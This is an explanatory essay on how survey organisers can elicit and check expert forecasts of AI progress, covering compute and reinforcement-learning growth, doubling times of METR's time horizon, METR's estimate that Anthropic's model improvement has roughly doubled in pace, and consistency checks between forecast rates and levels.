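
One explanation for the faster trend is that developers were again starting from a low base. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Until 2024, reinforcement learning used little of the compute spent on training language models, so developers could increase its share enormously at little cost.

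In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), Epoch AI expected the compute used for reinforcement learning, then growing tenfold every few months, to catch up with total training compute perhaps within a year and then slow to about a factor of 4 a year. It argued that reinforcement learning can grow this fast only while it is a small share of the total. Suppose it makes up 1% of training compute. Raising it tenfold adds 9% to the total, and raising it a hundredfold roughly doubles the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, which takes about a year at the usual growth rate.

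Ord adds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this compute improves performance comparatively little. In OpenAI's data, matching the gain from 100 times more compute when a model answers requires about 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. Such large increases were possible only because reinforcement learning started with very little compute, so Ord expects most further gains from this kind of training to come from longer, more expensive answers.

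The first half of the argument fits the data well. The capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The predicted slowdown is less evident. Epoch AI estimated that it would begin around the middle of 2026, but METR's November update still shows the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months. Reinforcement learning may have started from a lower base than Epoch AI thought, or gains from other sources, including AI's own contribution to AI research, may have replaced it. An expert who still expects the slowdown could be right, but should explain why it is late.

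### Reasons to expect slower growth in compute

Experts may also expect training compute itself to grow more slowly, most obviously because spending may not keep rising as fast. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which together account for the whole fivefold annual growth in compute. If budgets only doubled each year, compute would grow about threefold a year and its doubling time would be 7.6 months.

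Growth in training compute may also slow once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and estimates that runs of more than about 9 months aren't worthwhile. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing makes up for this, growth in training compute would fall to a factor of 3.6 a year.

The supply of chips could slow the growth of leading AI companies' computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that these companies' compute has grown faster than the world's, which can't continue once they hold most of it. Electricity is also a constraint, since the largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt and take about two years to build. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the current trends can last until 2030.

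Arguments of this kind have been partly right before. In 2022, Lohn and Musser warned in *AI and Compute* that the growth OpenAI had described, a doubling every 3.4 months, could not last and might already be slowing. That pace had indeed ended, but training compute kept growing about fivefold a year.

### Which questions suit which reference

Training compute is the right reference for questions about training runs, such as how large the biggest run will be in 2028 or when the first model will pass a legal threshold stated in FLOP. For questions about electricity demand, the right reference is installed capacity, and for questions about the chip market, it is quarterly sales. For questions about prices, organisers have to separate the cost of chips from the cost of results. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance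 falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, far faster than chips improve.

If experts are asked what AI agents will be able to do, the doubling time of task length is a better reference than that of computing power, because it requires no assumption about software. Organisers should then leave out the figure for computing power, since experts who see "5.2 months" may shift their estimates towards it even if they know it measures something else.

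Questions about how compute affects capability should include both references, such as a question about how export controls on chips would affect the time horizon in two years. Organisers can show experts the two doubling times with their periods, then ask how fast training compute would grow under the controls and how much of the software progress would continue. A spreadsheet can then calculate the horizon from the two answers, as in the example above.

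## Asking how the growth rate itself will change

Some experts expect a chip shortage to slow progress in 2028, while others expect AI to speed up AI research next year. A single doubling time can't express either view, because it describes either a constant growth rate or an average of changing rates. Organisers can ask for a changing rate in three ways: a doubling time for each period, a first doubling time plus the change in each later one, or a ceiling and the date of the slowdown.

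### A rate for each period

Suppose an expert expects a doubling time of 3 months next year and 12 months the year after. That makes four doublings in the first year and one in the second, so a time horizon of 20 hours would grow to 640 hours. Averaging the two doubling times gives 7.5 months, which would mean only 3.2 doublings and a time horizon of about 180 hours. Organisers should therefore add up the doublings rather than average the doubling times.

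This form suits abrupt changes, and the recent acceleration may have been abrupt. Epoch AI compared several curves on measures of AI capability, and the best was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other line. Several curves that steepen gradually also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

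A total's growth rate can also rise from one period to the next when none of its parts is growing any faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the revenue growth of leading AI companies as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold, annualised, in 2026 so far. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total raised the combined rate. That rate can approach tenfold this way but can't exceed it unless one of the companies speeds up. An expert who continued the series 3.2, 4.7, 8 would miss this limit.

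### A first doubling time and a change in each later one

Experts who expect a gradual change can say how long the next doubling will take and how much longer or shorter each later one will be. If the first doubling takes d months and each one takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T = d · (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

With a first doubling of 4 months and a starting level of 20 hours, a change of 10% per doubling has these effects:

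| Each doubling takes | Time for six doublings | Doublings in 24 months | Level after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 31 months | 4.9 | about 610 hours |
| as long as the last | 24 months | 6 | 1,280 hours |
| 10% less than the last | 19 months | 8.7 | about 8,300 hours |

The highest level is almost 14 times the lowest. For comparison, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that two of them shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Shortening it from 5.5 months to 4 raises a two-year forecast only threefold. In August, they noted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about the extent to which growth is faster than exponential, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.

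The pattern in the last row of the table also cannot continue indefinitely. As n grows, q^n shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches d / (1 − q), which is 4 / 0.1, or 40 months. Infinitely many doublings would have to fit into that time. After 36 months there would already have been almost 22, and the time horizon would be about 38,000 years of full-time work. An expert can reasonably expect doublings to shorten for a year or two, but organisers should ask when this will stop and what doubling time will follow.

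### A ceiling and a date of slowdown

Growth that starts exponentially and levels off often follows a logistic curve, the same S-shape that METR fits to agents' success rates. With a ceiling K, a starting level L0 and an early doubling time d, the level after a time t is

L(t) = K / (1 + (K/L0 − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

The growth rate falls as the level approaches the ceiling, and at half the ceiling it is half the original rate. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exactly exponential, so early data reveal very little about where the ceiling is. In each row of this table, the time horizon is 20 hours today and the early doubling time is 4 months:

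| Ceiling | Growth over the past year | Level in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 7.3-fold | 175 hours |
| 2,000 hours | 7.9-fold | 785 hours |
| 20,000 hours | 8.0-fold | 1,200 hours |
| none | 8-fold | 1,280 hours |

Nobody could tell 7.3-fold from 8-fold growth when single measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, yet the forecasts differ by a factor of seven. METR chose not to fit a logistic curve to its time horizons partly because small differences in the data would lead to very different ceilings. It also calls the logistic curve a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is a little too strong, because the data can only rule out low ceilings, and a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits as well as an exponential.

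An expert who has stated a doubling time needs to give only a ceiling or a date, because each determines the other. If the time horizon reaches half its ceiling after h months, the ceiling is L0 · (1 + 2^(h/d)), where L0 is today's time horizon and d is the doubling time in months. The ceiling is 1,300 hours for h = 24 and 2,580 hours for h = 28. Moving the date by four months nearly doubles the ceiling, so it is safer to ask for the date. A possible wording is "When will the time horizon be growing at half of today's rate?"

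Experts who expect growth to slow but not stop should give a growth rate for each period rather than a ceiling. For example, if budgets for training runs grew more slowly, training compute might settle at a longer doubling time and keep growing.

### What past data can settle

METR also compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. The straight line's poor fit matters most here, because people with exponential growth bias lean towards that curve.

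A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a fixed date, and so does a curve whose doublings each take 10% less time than the last. In the simplest hyperbola, the level is inversely proportional to the time left before that date, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Data could easily rule out such a steep acceleration without ruling out a mild one.

A reanalysis of METR's results, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, supports this. In its statistical model, steady exponential growth, two kinds of acceleration and a curve that levels off all fitted the data equally well. Yet the time horizon would reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 if growth stays exponential, and between July 2028 and March 2032 if the trend bends upwards as a quadratic on the logarithmic scale. An expert can therefore estimate the present doubling time fairly well from past time horizons,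 but needs other evidence, such as how AI companies work, to judge how it will change.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR gathered evidence of that sort at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

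On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because the index understates the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

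The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could still have seen a single jump followed by the old pace.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. They report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and they also mention disagreements within METR's team.

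Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published a curve of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, so it cannot confirm the estimate on its own.

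For now, the factor of two is the judgment of well-informed experts who could not publish most of their reasons. Forecasts that use it should carry the whole range from 1.3 to 3 through the calculation.

The episode also shows why organisers should ask for a number rather than whether progress has passed a threshold. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With errors this large, 1.97 and 2 are the same result, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's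 early warning threshold.

### Turning "twice as fast" into a doubling time

Steady progress is a straight line on the capabilities index, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. If each point still corresponds to the same number of doublings of the time horizon, the time horizon also doubles twice as many times a year, which halves its doubling time and squares its yearly growth factor. In general, when progress is s times as fast, the doubling time d becomes d/s and the yearly growth factor F becomes F^s.

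This table applies METR's range to a quantity that used to double every 4 months:

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Doubling time | Factor per year | From 20 hours, level after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 8 | 160 hours |
| 1.3 | 3.1 months | 15 | 300 hours |
| 2 | 2 months | 64 | 1,280 hours |
| 3 | 1.3 months | 512 | about 10,000 hours |

The Swiss students in Schonger and Sele's experiment badly misjudged how a change in the growth rate affects the resulting level, so a spreadsheet should be used to calculate levels from growth rates.

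The multiplier applies to the doubling time of the earlier period, so an expert who halves a recent doubling time, such as the 3.6 months from METR's November update, because "progress has doubled" may count the same acceleration twice. The time horizon trend shows a smaller change, since 3.6 months is only about 1.2 times as fast as the 131 days METR had measured for models since 2023. This doesn't contradict the Anthropic result, because the horizon trend includes other developers and any trend line that starts before October 2025 mixes the old pace with the new one.

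### From a faster pace to earlier dates

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's estimate to revise its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) first worked out how much of the faster pace was due to AI alone, a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale gives this figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra pace would give 1.8.

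Their own model had not predicted this. In August, even its most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

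All things considered, the forecasters all now expected this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The February date is the weakest of these results. It comes from the few simulations that matched a figure the model had given a very low probability, and the forecasters had no firm explanation for why the model had been wrong. It also depends heavily on using the middle of METR's range. At the lower end, a total speed-up of 1.3 with the same 80% share would put AI's part at 1.23. That would have surprised few people, since the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

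The group also described AI's contribution as five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Both findings can be true, because the first is about how much AI speeds up research and the second is about how far AI has come since 2025.

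Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agreed that full automation of AI research now looked closer, but was less convinced that progress would then keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI has to supply more research labour, the labour has to produce more useful research, and the research has to produce still better AI. Davidson thought METR's findings strengthened the case for the first step a lot and for the other two only slightly. The findings count against the view that extra labour barely helps without more compute for experiments, but they don't test the milder view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. An expert who holds the milder view could give a separate doubling time for each period, with the times shortening at first and then levelling out.

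In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected partly to the timing of people's revisions. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. But he also thought that much of the evidence had been available for months, so people who made large revisions in November should have made them earlier. He warned that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically, as the 10% changes per doubling do in the example above.

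### Keeping pace, level and productivity apart

People can understand "progress is twice as fast" in at least three ways. It can mean that the time horizon is twice as long, which is a single doubling, or four months' progress at the old pace. It can mean that the pace is twice as high, so the horizon doubles every two months instead of every four. Or it can mean that researchers are twice as productive, which raises the pace by much less, because labour is only one of the things research needs.

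Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Epoch AI's figures give a result in the same range. They have training compute growing fivefold a year and software tenfold, so the combined growth is 50-fold. Doubling the pace means squaring this to 2,500-fold. Compute still provides fivefold, so software has to provide 500-fold, which is 2.7 times its old pace, since 10^2.7 is about 500.

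Software in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the labour speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. The figure may now be about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The same model works in the other direction. Doubling researchers' speed makes software improve 1.41 times as fast, and with Epoch AI's figures the overall pace rises by a factor of only about 1.24. Starting from 20 hours and a 4-month doubling time, the three meanings lead to quite different forecasts:

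| What has doubled | Doubling time | Level after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 months | 160 hours |
| The level today, from 20 to 40 hours | 4 months | 320 hours |
| The productivity of researchers | 3.2 months | about 270 hours |
| The pace of progress | 2 months | 1,280 hours |

"Productivity" is ambiguous. A tenfold speed-up in Cotra's sense would give each researcher the equivalent of ten days for every calendar day, which is worth much more than replacing each researcher with a team of ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's estimate, but such reports are hard to interpret. When an earlier survey of Anthropic employees suggested a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR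 (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

Percentages can also mislead readers about a change in growth rate. Greenblatt described a drop in doubling time from 210 days to 135 as progress "maybe around 50% faster". That is right, since 210 / 135 is about 1.56, but a reader could easily think the doubling time had halved to 105 days.

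One remedy is to measure progress in months at an earlier pace. Chan and Huamani quote METR's result in this form: in the past year Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks as in the two years before. Lifland and Kokotajlo similarly spell out their scale, on which 1 means on pace with their scenario, 2 twice as fast and 0.5 half as fast. A questionnaire could combine the two:

1. *Pace.* "In 2027, how many months' worth of progress will the longest 50% time horizon of any released AI agent make, measured at its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025? An answer of 12 means the same pace, 24 means that it doubles twice as often, and 6 half as often."
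2. *AI's contribution.* "What would your answer be if developers could not use AI in their research?" This avoids asking for a percentage share, which experts could calculate in different ways.
3. *Productivity.* "How many times faster would researchers have to do all their work, without AI, to get as much done as they do with it?"
4. *Level.* "What will the time horizon be on 31 December 2027, in hours?"

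Organisers should state the doubling time for the reference period next to the first question and convert the answer into doublings themselves. If the doubling time was 4 months, an answer of 24 months means six doublings in 2027, and an answer of 18 months means four and a half.

Questions about AI research as a whole can instead use effective compute as the unit. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the progress between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms. The definition allows them about three months to adapt to the extra compute. Experts answering in this unit have to imagine a training run that nobody carried out. Months of progress are easier to picture, and organisers can compare the answers with METR's measurements when 2027 is over.

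## Checking that an expert's rates and levels agree

A starting level and an average doubling time determine the level at the end, so an expert who forecasts both a doubling time and a future level has answered the same question twice. If the forecast level differs a lot from the level the doubling time implies, either the expert has made a mistake or the organisers have misunderstood one of the answers. The expert is the best person to explain the discrepancy, so organisers should run the check while the expert is still there.

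### The procedure

Take an imaginary expert who forecasts the time horizon two years ahead.

1. Agree on the starting level. The organisers propose 16 hours at a 50% success rate, and the expert accepts. If an expert prefers another figure, the organisers should use that one in the calculations.
2. Ask for the average doubling time over the whole period. The expert says 4 months.
3. Ask separately for the level at the end. Other questions should come in between, so that the expert doesn't simply calculate the level from the doubling time. The expert says 100 hours.
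4. Calculate what each answer implies. At 4 months each, six doublings fit into two years, so the time horizon would grow 64-fold to 1,024 hours. A rise from 16 hours to 100 is only log2(100/16) = 2.64 doublings, and 24 / 2.64 gives a doubling time of about 9 months.
5. Show the expert the difference. A possible wording is "A doubling time of 4 months would take the time horizon from 16 hours to 1,024 in two years. Your forecast of 100 hours corresponds to a doubling time of about 9 months."
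6. Let the expert revise either answer, both or neither. Keep the original answers and note the reasons for any change.

The wording in step 5 leaves open which answer is wrong. If organisers told experts that their level was too low, many would probably raise it out of politeness, and the survey would produce higher forecasts than those experts really believed.

It also helps to show the values in between:

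| Month | Doubling every 4 months | Growing steadily to 100 hours | Adding 16 hours every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | 22 | 32 |
| 8 | 64 | 29 | 48 |
| 12 | 128 | 40 | 64 |
| 16 | 256 | 54 | 80 |
| 20 | 512 | 74 | 96 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 100 | 112 |

The expert can point to the first value in the second column that seems too high. If that is the 256 hours in month 16, the organisers can ask what would slow progress after the first year.

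### Why the doubling time has to be an average

Suppose the organisers had asked only how fast the time horizon doubles. The expert might have given the present pace, 4 months, while expecting it to slow down soon. Two more doublings at that pace would bring the time horizon to 64 hours after 8 months. If the doubling time then rose to 25 months, the time horizon would reach 100 hours at the end of the second year. These beliefs are consistent, but the check would show a tenfold gap between the expert's answers. If asked for the average doubling time over the two years, the expert should say 9 months, and the two answers would agree.

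Experts can also make mistakes when they average growth over several years. Averaging the doubling times of successive years, instead of adding up the doublings, makes growth look too slow, and averaging growth rates makes it look too fast. In an example from Levy and Tasoff, an investment grows 60% in every odd period and not at all in every even one. A person who ignores compounding treats this as steady growth of 30% per period, but the steady rate that gives the same result is 26.5%, since 1.265² is about 1.6. Levy and Tasoff found strong evidence of this error in their survey. Experts who expect the pace to change should therefore give a doubling time for each part of the period and let the organisers calculate the average.

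### The doublings ratio

The doublings ratio is the number of doublings implied by the stated level, divided by the number implied by the stated rate:

R = log2(L/L0) / (T/d)

Here L0 is the starting level, L the stated level at the end of a period of length T, and d the stated doubling time. For the expert in the example, R is 2.64 / 6, or 0.44. A ratio of 1 means that the answers agree, and a ratio below 1 means that the level is lower than the doubling time implies. (If all of the difference came from the bias, R would equal 1 − θ in Stango and Zinman's formula.)

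It is tempting to compare the expert's level with a straight line instead. Adding 16 hours every 4 months gives 112 hours, which is so close to 100 that the expert seems to have done just that. But the straight line depends on the length of the steps. All the lines in this table come from the same growth, a doubling every 4 months from 16 hours:

| Length of step | Hours added per step | Level after 24 months |
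|---|---|---|
| very short (the initial slope) | 2.8 a month | about 83 |
| 1 month | 3.0 | about 89 |
| 4 months | 16 | 112 |
| 1 year | 112 | 240 |
| 2 years | 1,008 | 1,024 |

With a single two-year step, nothing compounds, so there is no error. The same is true of Levy and Tasoff's formula, and they point out that dividing time more finely leads to larger mistakes. They mention a British payday lender that advertised loans at 1% a day. Someone who adds 1% for each day of the year expects a debt to grow to 4.65 times its original size, but with compounding it grows to almost 38 times.

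An answer of 240 hours could therefore also come from an expert who thinks linearly in yearly steps. Organisers usually don't know which steps an expert had in mind, but they don't need to know to use the doublings ratio, because it is the same in any unit of time. Dividing 24 months by 4 months gives 6, and so does dividing two years by a third of a year.

Even so, the same bias produces a lower ratio when an expert expects more doublings. A person who takes the gain from the first doubling and adds the same gain for each later doubling has a ratio of 0.79 over two doublings, 0.47 over six and 0.31 over twelve. If two experts both make this error, the one who expects faster growth will look more biased, so organisers should compare ratios only between experts who expect a similar number of doublings.

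The ratio also becomes erratic when growth is slow. With a doubling time of 48 months, the time horizon would rise from 16 hours to about 23 in two years. If the expert rounds this to 25, the ratio is 1.29, even though the two answers hardly differ. The difference in doublings is more useful here, since it is 0.14 for this expert and 3.4 for the one who said 100 hours.

### The date check

Solving the growth formula for time shows when the time horizon would reach a given level:

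t = d · log2(L/L0)

With a doubling time of 4 months, the time horizon would reach 100 hours after 4 · 2.64 = 10.6 months, more than a year earlier than the expert forecast. Experts may find this date easier to judge than the 1,024 hours, because they chose the level themselves and only have to judge when it will arrive. Schonger and Sele's students also did much better with times than with numbers of cases. The date gives the same information as the doublings ratio, since 10.6 months is 44% of 24 months.

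A separate question about a date adds something new. Suppose the organisers also asked the expert when the time horizon will reach 512 hours, which is five doublings above the start. These are the answers that would fit each way of thinking:

| The expert expects | 32 hours after | 512 hours after |
|---|---|---|
| a doubling every 4 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| a doubling every 9 months | 9 months | 45 months |
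| 16 more hours every 4 months | 4 months | 124 months |

An expert who forecasts 100 hours in two years could be assuming either slow exponential growth or a straight line, but asking for the date of 512 hours can separate the two. The threshold has to be several doublings away, because the straight line and the fast exponential give the same date for 32 hours. A date more than two years away also depends on what the expert expects to happen after the two years, so the organisers should ask about that before they draw conclusions.

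### What a mismatch can mean

The expert's level is 3.4 doublings lower than the stated doubling time implies. Linear thinking could explain nearly all of this, but so could several other things:

| What the expert may have had in mind | Doublings it explains |
|---|---|
| Adding 16 hours every 4 months | 3.2 |
| A slowdown to a doubling time of 25 months after month 8 | 3.4 |
| A logistic curve with a ceiling of 109 hours | 3.4 |
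| The time horizon at 80% success | 2.3 |
| A current time horizon of 8 hours instead of 16 | 1.0 |
| A doubling time of almost 4.5 months, rounded to 4 | 0.7 |

The figure for 80% success assumes that time horizons at that success rate are a fifth as long as those at 50%, as in METR's 2025 data. An expert who was thinking of 80% success and also started from a lower current level could give both answers without compounding incorrectly. Organisers should therefore ask what the expert had in mind before they attribute a low ratio to exponential growth bias.

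A ceiling can come from the tests rather than the AI systems. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks, so an expert may expect that nobody will have tasks long enough to measure a time horizon of 1,000 hours, and that published figures will stay near 100 hours. That is a sensible forecast of what METR will publish, but not of what AI agents will be able to do. The organisers should specify in the question which of the two they want.

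The doubling time can also be the less reliable answer. An expert may have repeated a figure from a well-known chart without considering whether the trend will last. In that case the 100 hours may be closer to what the expert believes.

If the expert had said 8 months and 1,024 hours, the ratio would be 2. The usual bias makes levels too low, so it can't explain this ratio. The expert may have given today's doubling time while expecting growth to speed up, or may have started from an unreleased model with a longer time horizon. The expert may also know about the bias and overcorrect for it, or may have given the mean of an uncertain level, which a few very high outcomes can pull far above the median.

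Forecasts given as levels don't always imply less growth than forecasts given as rates. *Home Price Expectations and Behavior* (Armona, Fuster and Zafar, 2016) reports a survey of American households in which 1,205 people first estimated the current value of a typical home in their area. A random half then predicted its value in one year and in five years, while the other half predicted the percentage change. People who predicted values expected more growth, especially over five years.

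Armona and colleagues suggest that neglected compounding may be part of the reason. Someone who thinks prices rise by x% a year may report five times x for five years, which is too low. But the effect is tiny at the modest growth these people expected. At 2% a year, prices rise by 10.4% over five years instead of 10%. Most of any sizeable difference must have come from something else, perhaps the way people round house prices.

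Each household answered in only one form, so the survey cannot show whether individuals contradicted themselves. Testing that requires the same person to answer in both forms. Budescu and Du (2007), in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, did this with a different pair of questions. Their participants gave both direct probabilities and quantiles, which are values that a quantity has a stated chance of falling below.

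### How much disagreement to accept

Small mismatches usually come from rounding. An expert who answers in whole months may say "4" for any doubling time from 3.5 to 4.5 months, which gives 5.3 to 6.9 doublings in two years. Any level from about 650 to 1,850 hours is therefore consistent with that answer, as is any doublings ratio from 0.89 to 1.14.

Rounding matters more when growth is faster:

| Stated doubling time | Levels after two years that agree with it |
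|---|---|
| 8 months | 113 to 147 hours |
| 4 months | about 650 to 1,850 hours |
| 3 months | about 1,850 to 12,400 hours |

If experts expect doubling times this short, the questionnaire should let them answer in weeks or half months.

Experts also round levels, often to figures such as 500 or 1,000. For a forecast with about six doublings, it seems reasonable to allow an error of one doubling in either direction, so the organisers would accept anything from 512 to 2,048 hours without comment. No study has established this limit, and it would be too loose for a forecast with only two doublings, where the range from rounding is a better guide. An answer of 100 hours falls outside both ranges, so it needs a follow-up question.

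Psychologists who study whether people's probability judgements are consistent face the same problem. In one dataset re-analysed in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023), participants could enter answers only with limited precision, so even flawless reasoning could produce small contradictions. Collins and colleagues treated every inconsistency of up to 0.01 on their measure as zero.

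### Precedents in surveys of economic growth

Economists who forecast the distant future also have to convert between rates and levels. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, needed income projections up to 2300 to estimate the damage from carbon emissions. It interviewed ten specialists in economic growth, including Daron Acemoglu and Robert Gordon, by video for about two hours each (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021, *The Social Cost of Carbon*).

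The interviewers asked experts for levels of income per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They acknowledged in their instructions that many economists think mainly in growth rates, so they let experts enter an average growth rate in a spreadsheet and see the resulting level. They also encouraged experts to "consciously pay attention to the levels" while changing the rates.

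The spreadsheet covered half of the check described above, because it converted rates into levels but not levels into rates. Experts who used it could not contradict themselves, so the interviews don't show how often their unaided rates and levels would have disagreed, or whether the spreadsheet improved their forecasts.

The interviewers also tested how well the experts knew past growth. They told the experts that the world economy grew by an average of 2.86% a year from 1980 to 2017, and asked for the averages in China, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. They defined the average as the constant rate that would lead from the first level to the last, which is also the average needed for the doublings ratio.

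Calculating the level that a growth rate implies can show that a reasonable-sounding rate is implausible. Rennert and colleagues combined the interviews with a statistical model, and in a few of its simulated futures, growth exceeded 5% a year until 2300. Over 279 years, that multiplies income by more than 800,000, to an average of over $10 billion per person, even though 5% a year may not seem absurd for a successful economy. The researchers limited such paths, partly because no country in their historical data had grown by more than 3% a year for a century.

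Christensen (2015) describes a survey that asked experts for average annual growth rates of income per person instead of levels. Organisers of such a survey have to calculate the income levels those rates imply before anyone can notice an impossible one.

Showing experts the consequences of their answers also fits established practice. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) summarises the three standard methods that the European Food Safety Authority uses. In one of them, the Delphi method, experts answer individually and then receive feedback. *Review of SEE guidelines* compares 16 guidelines for structured expert elicitation, covering feedback and revision among other things. Delphi feedback usually concerns the other experts' answers, whereas the check on rates and levels uses only the expert's own.

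### Whether consistent experts are more accurate

Research on consistency and accuracy has mostly dealt with probabilities. If two events cannot both happen and a person gives each a 30% chance, they should give a 60% chance that one of them happens. If they say 50%, we can tell they have made an error before we know the outcome.

People who avoid such errors tend to forecast better. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire on the rules of probability and gave it to participants in three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy. Participants who scored higher forecast more accurately in all three, and the score predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the researchers measured.

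Collins and colleagues tested whether giving more weight to people whose own answers are consistent improves a group's answers. In one dataset, 58 students judged the truth of related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether either of them was. In the best case, weighting by consistency reduced the group's average error by 21.4% compared with a simple average.

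Weighting people by their consistency worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Collins and colleagues explain that people who know the answer are consistent without trying. Others can be consistent if they see the statements together and notice the rule, but that is weak evidence that they know, for example, who walked on the moon first. Consistency on one topic was also a poor guide to accuracy on another. Some people were consistent and certain but wrong, so giving them more weight made the group's answer worse.

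These results support asking for the rate and the level at different points in the interview. They give less support for weighting consistent AI experts more heavily, because a matching rate and level mainly show that an expert can compound or used a calculator, and organisers can do the compounding for everyone. Most experts will also have a ratio near 1 after the revision.

Answers that agree can also both be wrong. Suppose another expert misremembers past growth and gives a doubling time of 14 months and a level of 52 hours. The answers match, since 24 months is 1.7 doublings at that rate, but if the time horizon keeps doubling every 4 months, both are badly wrong. *Probability Contracts* (2026), a study of language models' probability estimates, makes this distinction by measuring how far a model's answers disagree separately from how much error they have in common.

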